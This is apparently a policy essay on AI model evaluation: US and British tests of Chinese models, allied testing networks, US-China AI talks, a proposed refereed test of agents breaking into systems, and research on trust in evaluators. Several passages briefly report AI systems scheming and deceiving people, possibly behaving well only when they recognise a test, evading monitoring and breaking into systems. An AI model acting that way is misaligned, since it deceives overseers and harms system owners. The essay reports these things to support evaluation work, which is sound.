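| 8 July | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Similar to an American model released six months earlier | No publicly known attack hijacked it, but it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did |
| 23 July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated cyberattack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Its safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks |

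CAISI defended its methods most fully in the V4 Pro evaluation, because DeepSeek's own figures put the model only about two months behind. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and had included two that the models could not have trained on. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to show that it had set the model up properly.

On a public set of software problems, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On CAISI's private set, the scores were 44% and 60%. V4 Pro's training data may have included the public problems or similar ones. The private test may also be harder and so better at separating the two models. DeepSeek cannot tell which explanation is right, because developers cannot check a test that is kept secret from them.

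The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It contrasted CAISI's finding of a widening gap with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that showed a fairly steady one. The two sources use different benchmarks, so they can disagree without either being dishonest.

Several of CAISI's later findings favoured Chinese models, though a minister might have preferred to hear that American AI dominates. V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival on most of the tests, and GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 would have scored 5% to 10% lower without it. All of this makes CAISI's unfavourable findings about Chinese models easier to believe.

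The comparisons of safeguards need more care because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, while the American models had their developers' usual filters switched on. CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results. Its set-up is suited to testing what somebody could do with the downloaded files, but the results may not apply to a business that uses Z.ai's service.

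### What allied governments have tested together

In autumn 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The developers voluntarily gave the institutes access. Each chose and ran its own tests, and they published the results together.

The American and British institutes' cyber tests in the o1 report ranked the model differently. On the American institute's 40 challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%. On the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%. Neither ally had an obvious reason to favour one American developer over another, so the difference most likely came from the choice of tasks. If a Chinese institute and an American one had disagreed by that much, each would probably have accused the other of cheating.

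A larger group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China does not belong. The network has run three joint exercises:

- In 2024 American, British and Singaporean testers tried out the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change the scores.
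- In early 2025 Singapore led tests of whether two models' safeguards worked in ten languages. They tended to work somewhat better in English, and people had to check the automated grading.
- In mid-2025 the members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

The exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and none of them determined whether a frontier model was safe. They still matter for rival governments, because two countries can't usefully compare results unless they can get the same score from the same model.

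The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The change matched American policy, since the US institute had dropped the word six months earlier. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for American interests. The Chinese government would find it hard to treat such a network as neutral.

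In July 2026 members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as support for outside evaluators. The guide covers tests in which a computer grades a model's answers. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, check the automated grader against human judgement and record every change to the test.

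One piece of advice is that evaluators should always grade answers the same way but need not always ask the questions the same way. A prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is, as Z.ai's mathematics prompt shows. An American tester who gave every model identical prompts could therefore be unintentionally unfair to a Chinese one.

The guide does not cover how to test safeguards, AI agents or a model's tendency to misbehave, or how to interpret results. Ten friendly governments have agreed on how to run question-and-answer tests, but not yet on how to test whether an agent will attack someone's computer, or on what score should cause concern.

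The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 addressed a harder question, how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. The results came out a week after the model's release on 16 July. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. But in one of ten attempts, it completed an entire simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

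The two institutes listed the limits of their work, including a small set of benchmarks and a simulated network with no defenders. They did not say which institute ran which test, so readers can't treat the result as two independent findings. Their publications also differ slightly. GLM-5.2 scored about 21% on the browser tasks in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later.

Their estimates of China's progress differ more, partly because they cover different tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like the best closed models of four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, while CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind. AISI's figure is for cyber tasks, and CAISI's covers five subjects. On cyber tasks alone, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with a model released four months earlier, which is within AISI's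 range.

### A report that many states endorse

China takes part in the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The UK government pays for it, and AISI provides its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project. About 100 experts contributed to each of the full reports, published in January 2025 and February 2026.

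About 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, as do outside researchers, companies and campaign groups, but the writers decide the final text. This protects the report from a government that wants a paragraph removed, although a sceptic could still object that one state pays for everything. The United States declined to endorse the 2026 report, according to Time magazine.

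The report is useful because it gives officials in different countries the same summary of the evidence. But its writers review published research and don't test models themselves. If developers keep a dangerous result secret, the experts can't include it, no matter how many countries nominated them. A government can also endorse a chapter on cyberattacks without letting anyone examine a model, so its endorsement commits it to very little.

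### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume them. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements. Both promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the Americans called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese an "AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would happen by November.

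The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a speech on 10 November in which Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is more modest than exchanging results, because two governments can describe their methods to each other without learning what the other found.

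A week after Bessent's speech, public statements also left unclear who would staff the incident channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutions.

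Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither article mentions testing any model, and two days after the summit no separate session of the dialogue had become public.

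Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any global regulation of AI, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported. His opposition rules out a joint testing body with power over American companies for now.

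Researchers have proposed more than the governments have. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for international funds for research on AI safety and on ways for states to verify each other's claims about AI. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of joint research by how much they might spread dangerous skills or secrets, and judged verification methods and shared protocols to be among the more suitable. Neither proposal sets out a particular test, though such a test can be quite small.

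### A small test that both countries could run

The two governments first have to choose what to test, and a good subject is whether an AI agent with an ordinary job breaks into a computer system it has no permission to use. Both have reason to care about this after the Hugging Face break-in, and Triolo named unauthorised access by an AI agent as a likely reason for one government to alert the other. Hacking skill and pathogens are worse subjects, because a joint test of hacking skill would show each side how well the other could attack it, and a test on pathogens could spread dangerous knowledge.

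The arrangement could work like this:

1. Each country writes 200 tasks and sends them to a referee in a third country. Each task gives the agent a job and a simulated system that it could break into to finish faster.
2. Each country registers the model it will test, by giving the referee a digital fingerprint of the model's files. If anyone changes the files, the fingerprint changes too.
3. The referee then draws 100 tasks at random from each country's list, so that neither side can train its model on the final set.
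4. Both countries run all 200 tasks on the same two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese. Each also runs them on its own registered model.
5. Both send the referee their scores and complete records by the same deadline. The referee releases the scores to both at once.
6. The referee reruns 40 tasks, chosen at random, on each registered model, under supervision in the country that owns it.

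The two open-weight models show whether the countries are measuring the same thing. If a model breaks in on about 30% of tasks, chance alone could easily make two sets of 200 runs differ by up to nine percentage points. A gap of 25 points would mean somebody had set up the test differently, and the referee should find out why before anyone looks at the registered models.

This step could also lead institutes to report findings that go against their own country's interest. For example, a Chinese institute might report that a Chinese open-weight model often broke into systems. Such findings would persuade the officials in Indonesia.

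Singapore would be a plausible referee, since it has led joint tests and has close ties with both the United States and China. Beijing might object that Singapore belongs to a network that includes the United States but not China. Each government could instead name three acceptable countries from a list the other draws up. The referee also needs several years' funding in advance.

### What each side would reveal and could hide

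| Stage | What a country reveals | What it could fake or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks | What kinds of misconduct it knows how to look for | It could write tasks that its own models have practised |
| Registering a model | The model's existence, if it is unreleased | It could keep a more dangerous model out of the test |
| Running the tasks | Its testing tools and how much computing it uses | It could give the agent too little time to misbehave |
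| Sending the results | How often its model broke the rules | It could leave out the worst runs |
| The referee's visit | Supervised use of the model | It could run a different model behind the same screen |

The referee can deal with some of this. Suppose a model breaks into a system on 20 of the 200 tasks, and its government admits to only two. If the referee reruns 40 randomly chosen tasks, the chance that they include at least one of the 18 hidden cases is more than 98%. The model might behave differently the second time, so one mismatch would not prove fraud, but several would be hard to explain. The government would also have to fake the records of the hidden cases, since it must submit records for all 200 tasks.

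To prevent a switch of models, the referee could check the fingerprint with its own software on the computer that runs the test, but some developers will refuse to let foreign software read their most valuable files. A developer could also train its model to recognise such tests and behave well in them, and neither the fingerprint nor the rerun would reveal this.

The arrangement cannot show that a country has registered its most dangerous model. A laboratory can keep an unreleased model on its own servers, and the referee has no right to search for it. A good result would therefore be evidence about little besides the registered model. The agreement could require each country to include a model that its developers already use internally, but the other side would have to trust that country's word on which model that was.

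The exchange would also be uneven, because the United States can already download many of China's best models, while China cannot download the best American ones. China would gain some verified information about the American models, and the United States would gain mainly a result that other countries might believe. China could make the exchange more even by registering models that it has not yet released.

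### Espionage, delay and weak standards

Opponents of any joint body will first raise the risk of spying. On 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by "distillation", or training on another model's answers, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) repeated the charge and warned Americans against depending on Chinese models. A government that believes these accusations will be reluctant to invite Chinese testers.

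In the small test, Chinese staff would never use a closed American model, and the records would go to the referee. Even if all the records leaked, they would cover only a few hundred tasks. By comparison, in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation. Leaked tasks are a bigger worry, because they show what a country's testers know how to detect. Each side could keep its best tasks for its own use.

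The same congressional report warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This is a reason to involve more kinds of testers, including Chinese ones who know the language and the training data. But it also means that Washington should not relax its own checks because a joint test went well.

Delay is a fair objection to bodies that need every member's consent. The network took from December 2025 to July 2026 to turn its discussions in San Diego into a guide that leaves out AI agents, and developers released several generations of models in the meantime. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 in a week because they already had the tests and didn't need China's consent. A joint US-China test would be far slower, so no model's release should wait for it. It could run once a year and focus on whether the two countries' methods agree.

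The last objection is that rivals will settle for the easiest test that both can pass. The network's guide gives this some support, since even allies postponed the hardest subjects. One protection is to let each country write half the tasks without the other's approval, so that neither can remove tasks it fears. The referee would check only that a task works and contains nothing dangerous.

The agreement should also have no pass mark. If the referee publishes only the number of break-ins and the conditions of the test, each government can decide how many are too many, and its institute can keep using stricter tests. A developer might still quote a low number in an advertisement, but customers could see that it came from 200 tasks on one kind of misconduct.

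## Finding out whether the body is believed

An American and a Chinese institute could run their joint test without a mistake and still find that officials in Indonesia don't believe the result. An evaluator has to find out who believes it, and one overall trust score doesn't show that. Suppose it surveys 1,000 members of the public, 50 officials and the heads of five developers, and 70% of them say they trust it. If all five heads stopped trusting it, the score would fall by only about half a percentage point, even though they decide whether the evaluator sees any unreleased models.

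Researchers can survey the public about whether it believes an evaluator's findings. For officials and frontier developers, behaviour is better evidence than answers, because there are too few developers to survey and an official or executive may praise an evaluator and then ignore its reports.

A high score on a survey of trust in an evaluator doesn't show that its findings are right, either. Investors trusted the AAA ratings on mortgage securities until the securities began to fail. It takes repeat tests or later events to show whether an evaluator's findings are right.

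### How much a company's name lowers trust

Most experiments on funding and trust concern food or medicine. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) told 526 Americans about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. The study's possible partners were Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (a government agency) and the Union of Concerned Scientists (a campaigning nonprofit). Each participant saw one of the 15 possible combinations of these partners, chosen at random.

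Participants then rated statements about the partners, for example that they would "hide important findings if they don't support their organizations". The researchers combined the answers into a fairness score from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 627 people, concerned the possible benefits of genetically modified grain and used the Food and Drug Administration as the government agency. These are some of the average scores:

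| Partners | Trans fats | Modified grain |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's with all three others | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| The three others without Kellogg's | 5.29 | 5.03 |
| Government agency alone | 4.91 | 4.97 |
| Purdue University alone | 5.17 | 5.05 |
| Union of Concerned Scientists alone | 5.42 | 5.12 |

Each row is based on only 26 to 44 people per experiment, so the averages across all 15 combinations are more reliable. Including Kellogg's lowered the score by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. These drops are roughly 0.7 and 0.55 standard deviations, judging by the spread of answers within each group, which is a large effect for a single name. Including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised the score by 0.41 and 0.27 points, less than half the size of the Kellogg's effect. Neither the university nor the government agency reliably changed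 the score.

People who gave a partnership a low fairness score were also less willing to change their diet because of its results and less likely to want the government to pay attention to those results. Besley and colleagues note that their analysis can't prove the perceived unfairness caused these responses.

Students in an earlier trial had liked Kellogg's more than similar companies, so an unpopular company might do more damage. The participants were paid volunteers recruited online, not a representative sample. They also judged research that had not yet produced results, so some might have thought better of the partnership if Kellogg's had helped pay for a study that found trans fats harmful.

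In a third experiment, 222 people described a partnership in their own words. Of those whose partnership included Kellogg's, 69% called the company a problem and 30% said that the other partners might keep it in check. An evaluator that puts developers on its board alongside other groups is counting on people to believe that those groups will keep the developers in check, which was the less common reaction here. Of the people whose partnership had no company, 17% still worried about bias.

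In a follow-up study, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence* (2019), Besley, Zahry and colleagues found that telling people about procedures for limiting a conflict of interest did little to make research with an industry partner seem fairer.

People expect to react more strongly than that. The Pew Research Center surveyed 4,464 American adults in January 2019, and 57% said they trusted research more when the data was public, while 58% said they trusted it less when industry funded it. But Pew asked people to predict their reaction to one fact at a time. Someone who reads both facts in the same press release may mostly remember the industry funding.

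### Doctors who could judge the methods themselves

Doctors can assess a medical trial without relying on the funder's name, so they ought to be less affected by it. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues tested this in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). They sent American internists invented trial summaries for three imaginary drugs, and 269 doctors, about half of those asked, replied. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named the funder as a drug company, as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, or not at all.

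Rigour mattered most. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about three times as high after a very rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one. The odds were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when NIH had, so if half of doctors were willing to prescribe a drug after an NIH trial, about a third would be after a company's.

The doctors discounted rigorous and sloppy company trials by a similar amount. Some discount is reasonable even for a rigorous trial, because a company may have run others and not published them. Still, a developer that pays for an excellent evaluation should expect expert readers to give it less credit than it deserves.

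Two later trials found smaller effects or none. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation of clinical trial results*, Dutch psychiatrists read a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. They rated the trial equally reliable and relevant whether or not the summary disclosed industry funding, though many were wary of the industry. They were more critical when the drug appeared to work. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that such disclosures greatly affected general practitioners' confidence in the conclusions.

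The results may conflict because the countries, specialities and imaginary drugs differed. Busy readers may also miss a line about funding. An evaluator therefore can't assume that it will lose its expert readers by disclosing an awkward funder.

Readers' own interests may also affect what they believe. The Dutch psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or received company money found the trial more credible than their colleagues did, and those with more scientific experience found it less credible. A survey about AI evaluators should ask respondents whether they have worked for a developer or own shares in one.

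### What the polls on AI evaluators asked

Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) is based on 2,036 interviews in the United States between 28 August and 4 September 2025. Fathom asked people how much they trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails".

| Group | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Independent subject matter experts | 56% | 33% |
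| Independent organisations | 54% | 36% |
| Nonprofit organisations | 51% | 36% |
| Technology companies developing AI | 50% | 42% |
| State government agencies | 44% | 47% |
| Federal government agencies | 42% | 49% |

In Fathom's survey, independent experts led technology companies on trust by six points overall and by one point among Republicans. Fathom's conclusion that Americans trust the experts "far more than government or industry" is therefore fair for government but overstated for industry. Only 22% of respondents trusted the experts a lot, compared with 20% for the companies. The question also described the experts as including people from public interest groups, which probably raised trust in them.

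Fathom also polls on a policy it campaigns for. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of licensed private evaluators and 17% a negative one. The same page calls these evaluators a key component of Fathom's work on governance. In April 2026, Fathom (2026) applauded a Virginia law that ordered a study of such evaluators.

Fathom takes no corporate donations, so it isn't trying to please a developer, but like any campaigner it has a reason to make its own proposal sound attractive. It defines an IVO as an "independent, expert-led organization", a description few people would object to. Under the proposal, companies would volunteer for verification and could choose from a marketplace of verifiers. A fairer poll would tell half the respondents that companies could choose their verifier and check whether the 67% figure held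 for that group.

Fathom's next survey asked tougher questions. According to Fathom's *New Poll*, respondents first rated twenty principles, then rated them again with a drawback attached, such as verification "even if it slows innovation", and finally chose between competing principles. Fathom says its full report, *AI Governance*, shows where the consensus breaks down. Its press release announced "durable, bipartisan demand" for the kind of governance it favors, while Axios headlined its story *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Anyone citing this survey may want to check the results for the particular trade-off they care about.

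Universities and polling firms with no proposal of their own also find strong support for outside checks. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of American adults supported requiring AI companies "to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The pollsters questioned 1,202 people between 24 and 27 September, according to an agency report in Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July poll of 1,690 adults, 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

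Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fathom's figure a year earlier was 50%, but the wording could account for much of the difference, because Quinnipiac asked about the leaders in general and Fathom asked whether companies would build proper guardrails. The two polls therefore don't establish that trust collapsed after the Hugging Face break-in.

People can also support having an evaluator without believing its findings. A University of Maryland survey found that 78% favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems. In Fathom's survey, only 42% trusted federal agencies to ensure that AI had proper guardrails. Many people apparently want the government to inspect AI even though they don't much trust the government, and they might feel the same about an evaluator.

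*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 American adults which of six arrangements they would trust most to manage powerful AI. The choices included the US government, a private company and no oversight. Respondents preferred partnerships between several countries or between government and business, though they also thought American dominance in AI was very important.

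That is encouraging for jointly governed bodies, but people can prefer one of six options without having much confidence in it. In Fathom's 2025 survey, only 43% of respondents were confident that government and technology companies could work together on guardrails.

The Virginia General Assembly told its technology commission to study whether the state should license private evaluators. Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026), of Virginia State University, conducted a survey for their report to the commission. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. The respondents thought private evaluators were useful mainly for high-risk systems, and rated a mixture of private evaluators and other checks "at least as favorably" as private evaluators alone.

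One of Kalkar's co-authors also works at Virginia State University, so the two reports are connected. The ratings would mean something different if the respondents were AI professionals rather than ordinary Virginians, so anyone who cites the survey should say who answered it.

### A survey experiment on four funding arrangements

These polls cover evaluators in general. A new body needs to know how its own funding would affect people's reaction to a finding, and it could test this before choosing a funder.

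Everyone in the experiment would read the same short report, in which an invented evaluator says that a new model meets a government's limit on help with cyberattacks. Only the sentence about funding would vary:

1. The developer chose the evaluator and paid it.
2. Developers paid into a fund, whose independent administrator chose the evaluator.
3. The government paid the evaluator from taxes.
4. Charitable foundations paid the evaluator, which takes no money from developers.

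The sentence about funding should come before the finding. Besley and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who learn a result first and dislike it may pay less attention to how fair the process was.

Respondents would estimate how likely the model is to meet the limit, before and after reading the report. They would also rate the evaluator's fairness, on a scale like the one Besley and colleagues used, and say whether the developer should be allowed to release the model.

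The two probabilities show how much weight people give the evaluator. Someone who moves from 50% to 60% has multiplied the odds by 1.5. A pass from the rigorous evaluator in the earlier example should multiply the odds by 9.5, which would take the same person to 90%. An evaluator that has measured its own error rates can therefore find out whether people believe it too little or too much, which an ordinary trust score can't show.

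The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting:

people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a difference of 0.2, the formula gives about 390 people in each group, or about 1,570 in all. On Besley's scale, 0.2 standard deviations is about a quarter of a point, far less than the effect of adding Kellogg's. Aiming to detect a difference this small makes sense because all four groups would read about the same evaluator and developer.

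Four groups make six pairs to compare. If the researchers test every pair at the 5% level, they have about a one in five chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real. They could avoid this by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the direct fee against the pooled fund. If they want all six, they can use a stricter threshold, which would raise the required sample to about 2,400 people.

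Showing half the respondents a report that the model failed would also be useful. A reader who worries about bias should discount a pass that the developer paid for but take a fail very seriously. If people discount both equally, they are reacting to the developer's name without considering which result its funding would favor. This version needs far more people because it compares two differences instead of two averages. Detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between those differences takes about 785 people in each of four groups, or 3,140 in all, even if the study tests only two of the funding arrangements.

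Some respondents won't notice who paid. In Besley's third experiment, 305 people finished the survey, but the researchers kept only 222 after removing those who had answered basic questions wrongly or taken part before. The main result of the AI experiment should include everyone, because readers of real reports miss such details too. A separate result could cover only the attentive respondents.

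With 390 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations. If the experiment measured no difference, that would rule out a true difference much larger than this, and a body could then choose its funding on other grounds.

The body would learn little about officials from the same experiment. With 60 officials split into two groups of 30, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.7 standard deviations, roughly the size of the effect Kellogg's had.

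### What governments and developers do with a finding

Officials and developers show some trust in an evaluator when they act on its findings, particularly when they give something up to do so. But they could nearly always have acted for another reason.

| What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day | OpenAI could confirm the flaws itself |
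| In 2025 Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic released a later version | Anthropic's staff had seen similar behaviour in their own tests |
| In May 2026 METR criticised an Anthropic risk report, and in October Anthropic gave METR access like an employee's | Amodei had publicly promised to admit evaluators |
| In summer 2026 METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, and in November OpenAI made a new agreement with METR | OpenAI had signed the White House accord |
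| The US commerce secretary cited CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek as a reason not to rely on foreign AI | His department already promoted American AI |

The ChatGPT Agent case shows that CAISI's testers were competent, but not that OpenAI trusted them. A developer can repeat an attack on its own system and see that it works, whoever reported it. Trust matters more for a finding that the developer can't easily check, such as a judgement that its safety culture is poor.

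The Opus 4 case is slightly better evidence. Apollo reported that the early version often schemed and deceived people. Anthropic published this in its system card for the final model, and had Apollo test Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. Anthropic would have had little reason to invite Apollo back if it thought the tests were worthless, although dropping a critic would also have looked bad.

The same doubt applies to METR's new access at both companies. Few evaluators could replace METR, so a developer that needs a well-known outside evaluator may invite it back without believing everything it writes. It would be more persuasive evidence of belief if a developer delayed a profitable release because of an outside finding that its own staff disputed.

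Governments readily cite findings that support what they already want to do, as the commerce secretary did. A better test of whether the body is believed is a finding that hurts the government's own industry, such as the evidence from atomic-bomb survivors that led to stricter recommended radiation limits.

The United States pays for half of that research but still allows its workers a radiation dose of up to 50 millisieverts a year instead of the recommended 20. A government can believe a finding and decide that acting on it costs too much, so inaction doesn't prove distrust either.

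An evaluator can learn more from a complete record of its reports than from a few striking cases. For each report, it should note what the recipient did in the next three months and whether the recipient could check the finding itself. The record should include clean reports for comparison. If developers delayed 4 of 10 releases after an adverse report and 9 of 30 after a clean one, the difference between 40% and 30% could easily be chance.

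### When a rule makes the body more honest but not more trusted

Besley's follow-up suggests that an evaluator could adopt good conflict-of-interest rules and find that the public hardly notices. It should keep the rules anyway, because their main purpose is to prevent wrong findings. But the lack of trust still does harm. In the earlier example, a regulator with the 91% threshold that mistook the rigorous evaluator for the lenient one would refuse all 780 models that passed, including 760 good ones.

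The evaluator could publish how often independent repeat checks agreed with its findings, and invite its critics to choose which findings to recheck. Describing the rules again probably won't help. Some people will remain unconvinced. Research cited by Besley and colleagues found that fair procedures make little difference to people who are morally certain of the right answer. An evaluator should aim its efforts at people who are still unsure and have a decision to make.

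A rule can also raise trust without improving the work. For example, a body could appoint a famous judge as chair and give her no power over its reports. If the body is lenient but customers think it is rigorous because of the judge, they will use all 892 models it passes, expecting about 23 to be bad when 100 are. The body should either let the judge order repeat tests and publish the results, or leave her name off its letterhead until somebody has checked how accurate the body is.

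The hardest choice is whether to adopt a rule that makes one audience trust the evaluator more but makes its findings less reliable. Developers would trust an evaluator more if they could approve its reports, and the public might prefer one that never hired anybody from the industry, even if its testers then missed more. Suppose such a rule doubled the number of bad models the rigorous evaluator passed, from 20 to 40. The body should reject the rule even if a survey shows that it increases trust, because the more people trusted the evaluator, the more of them would use those extra 20 models.
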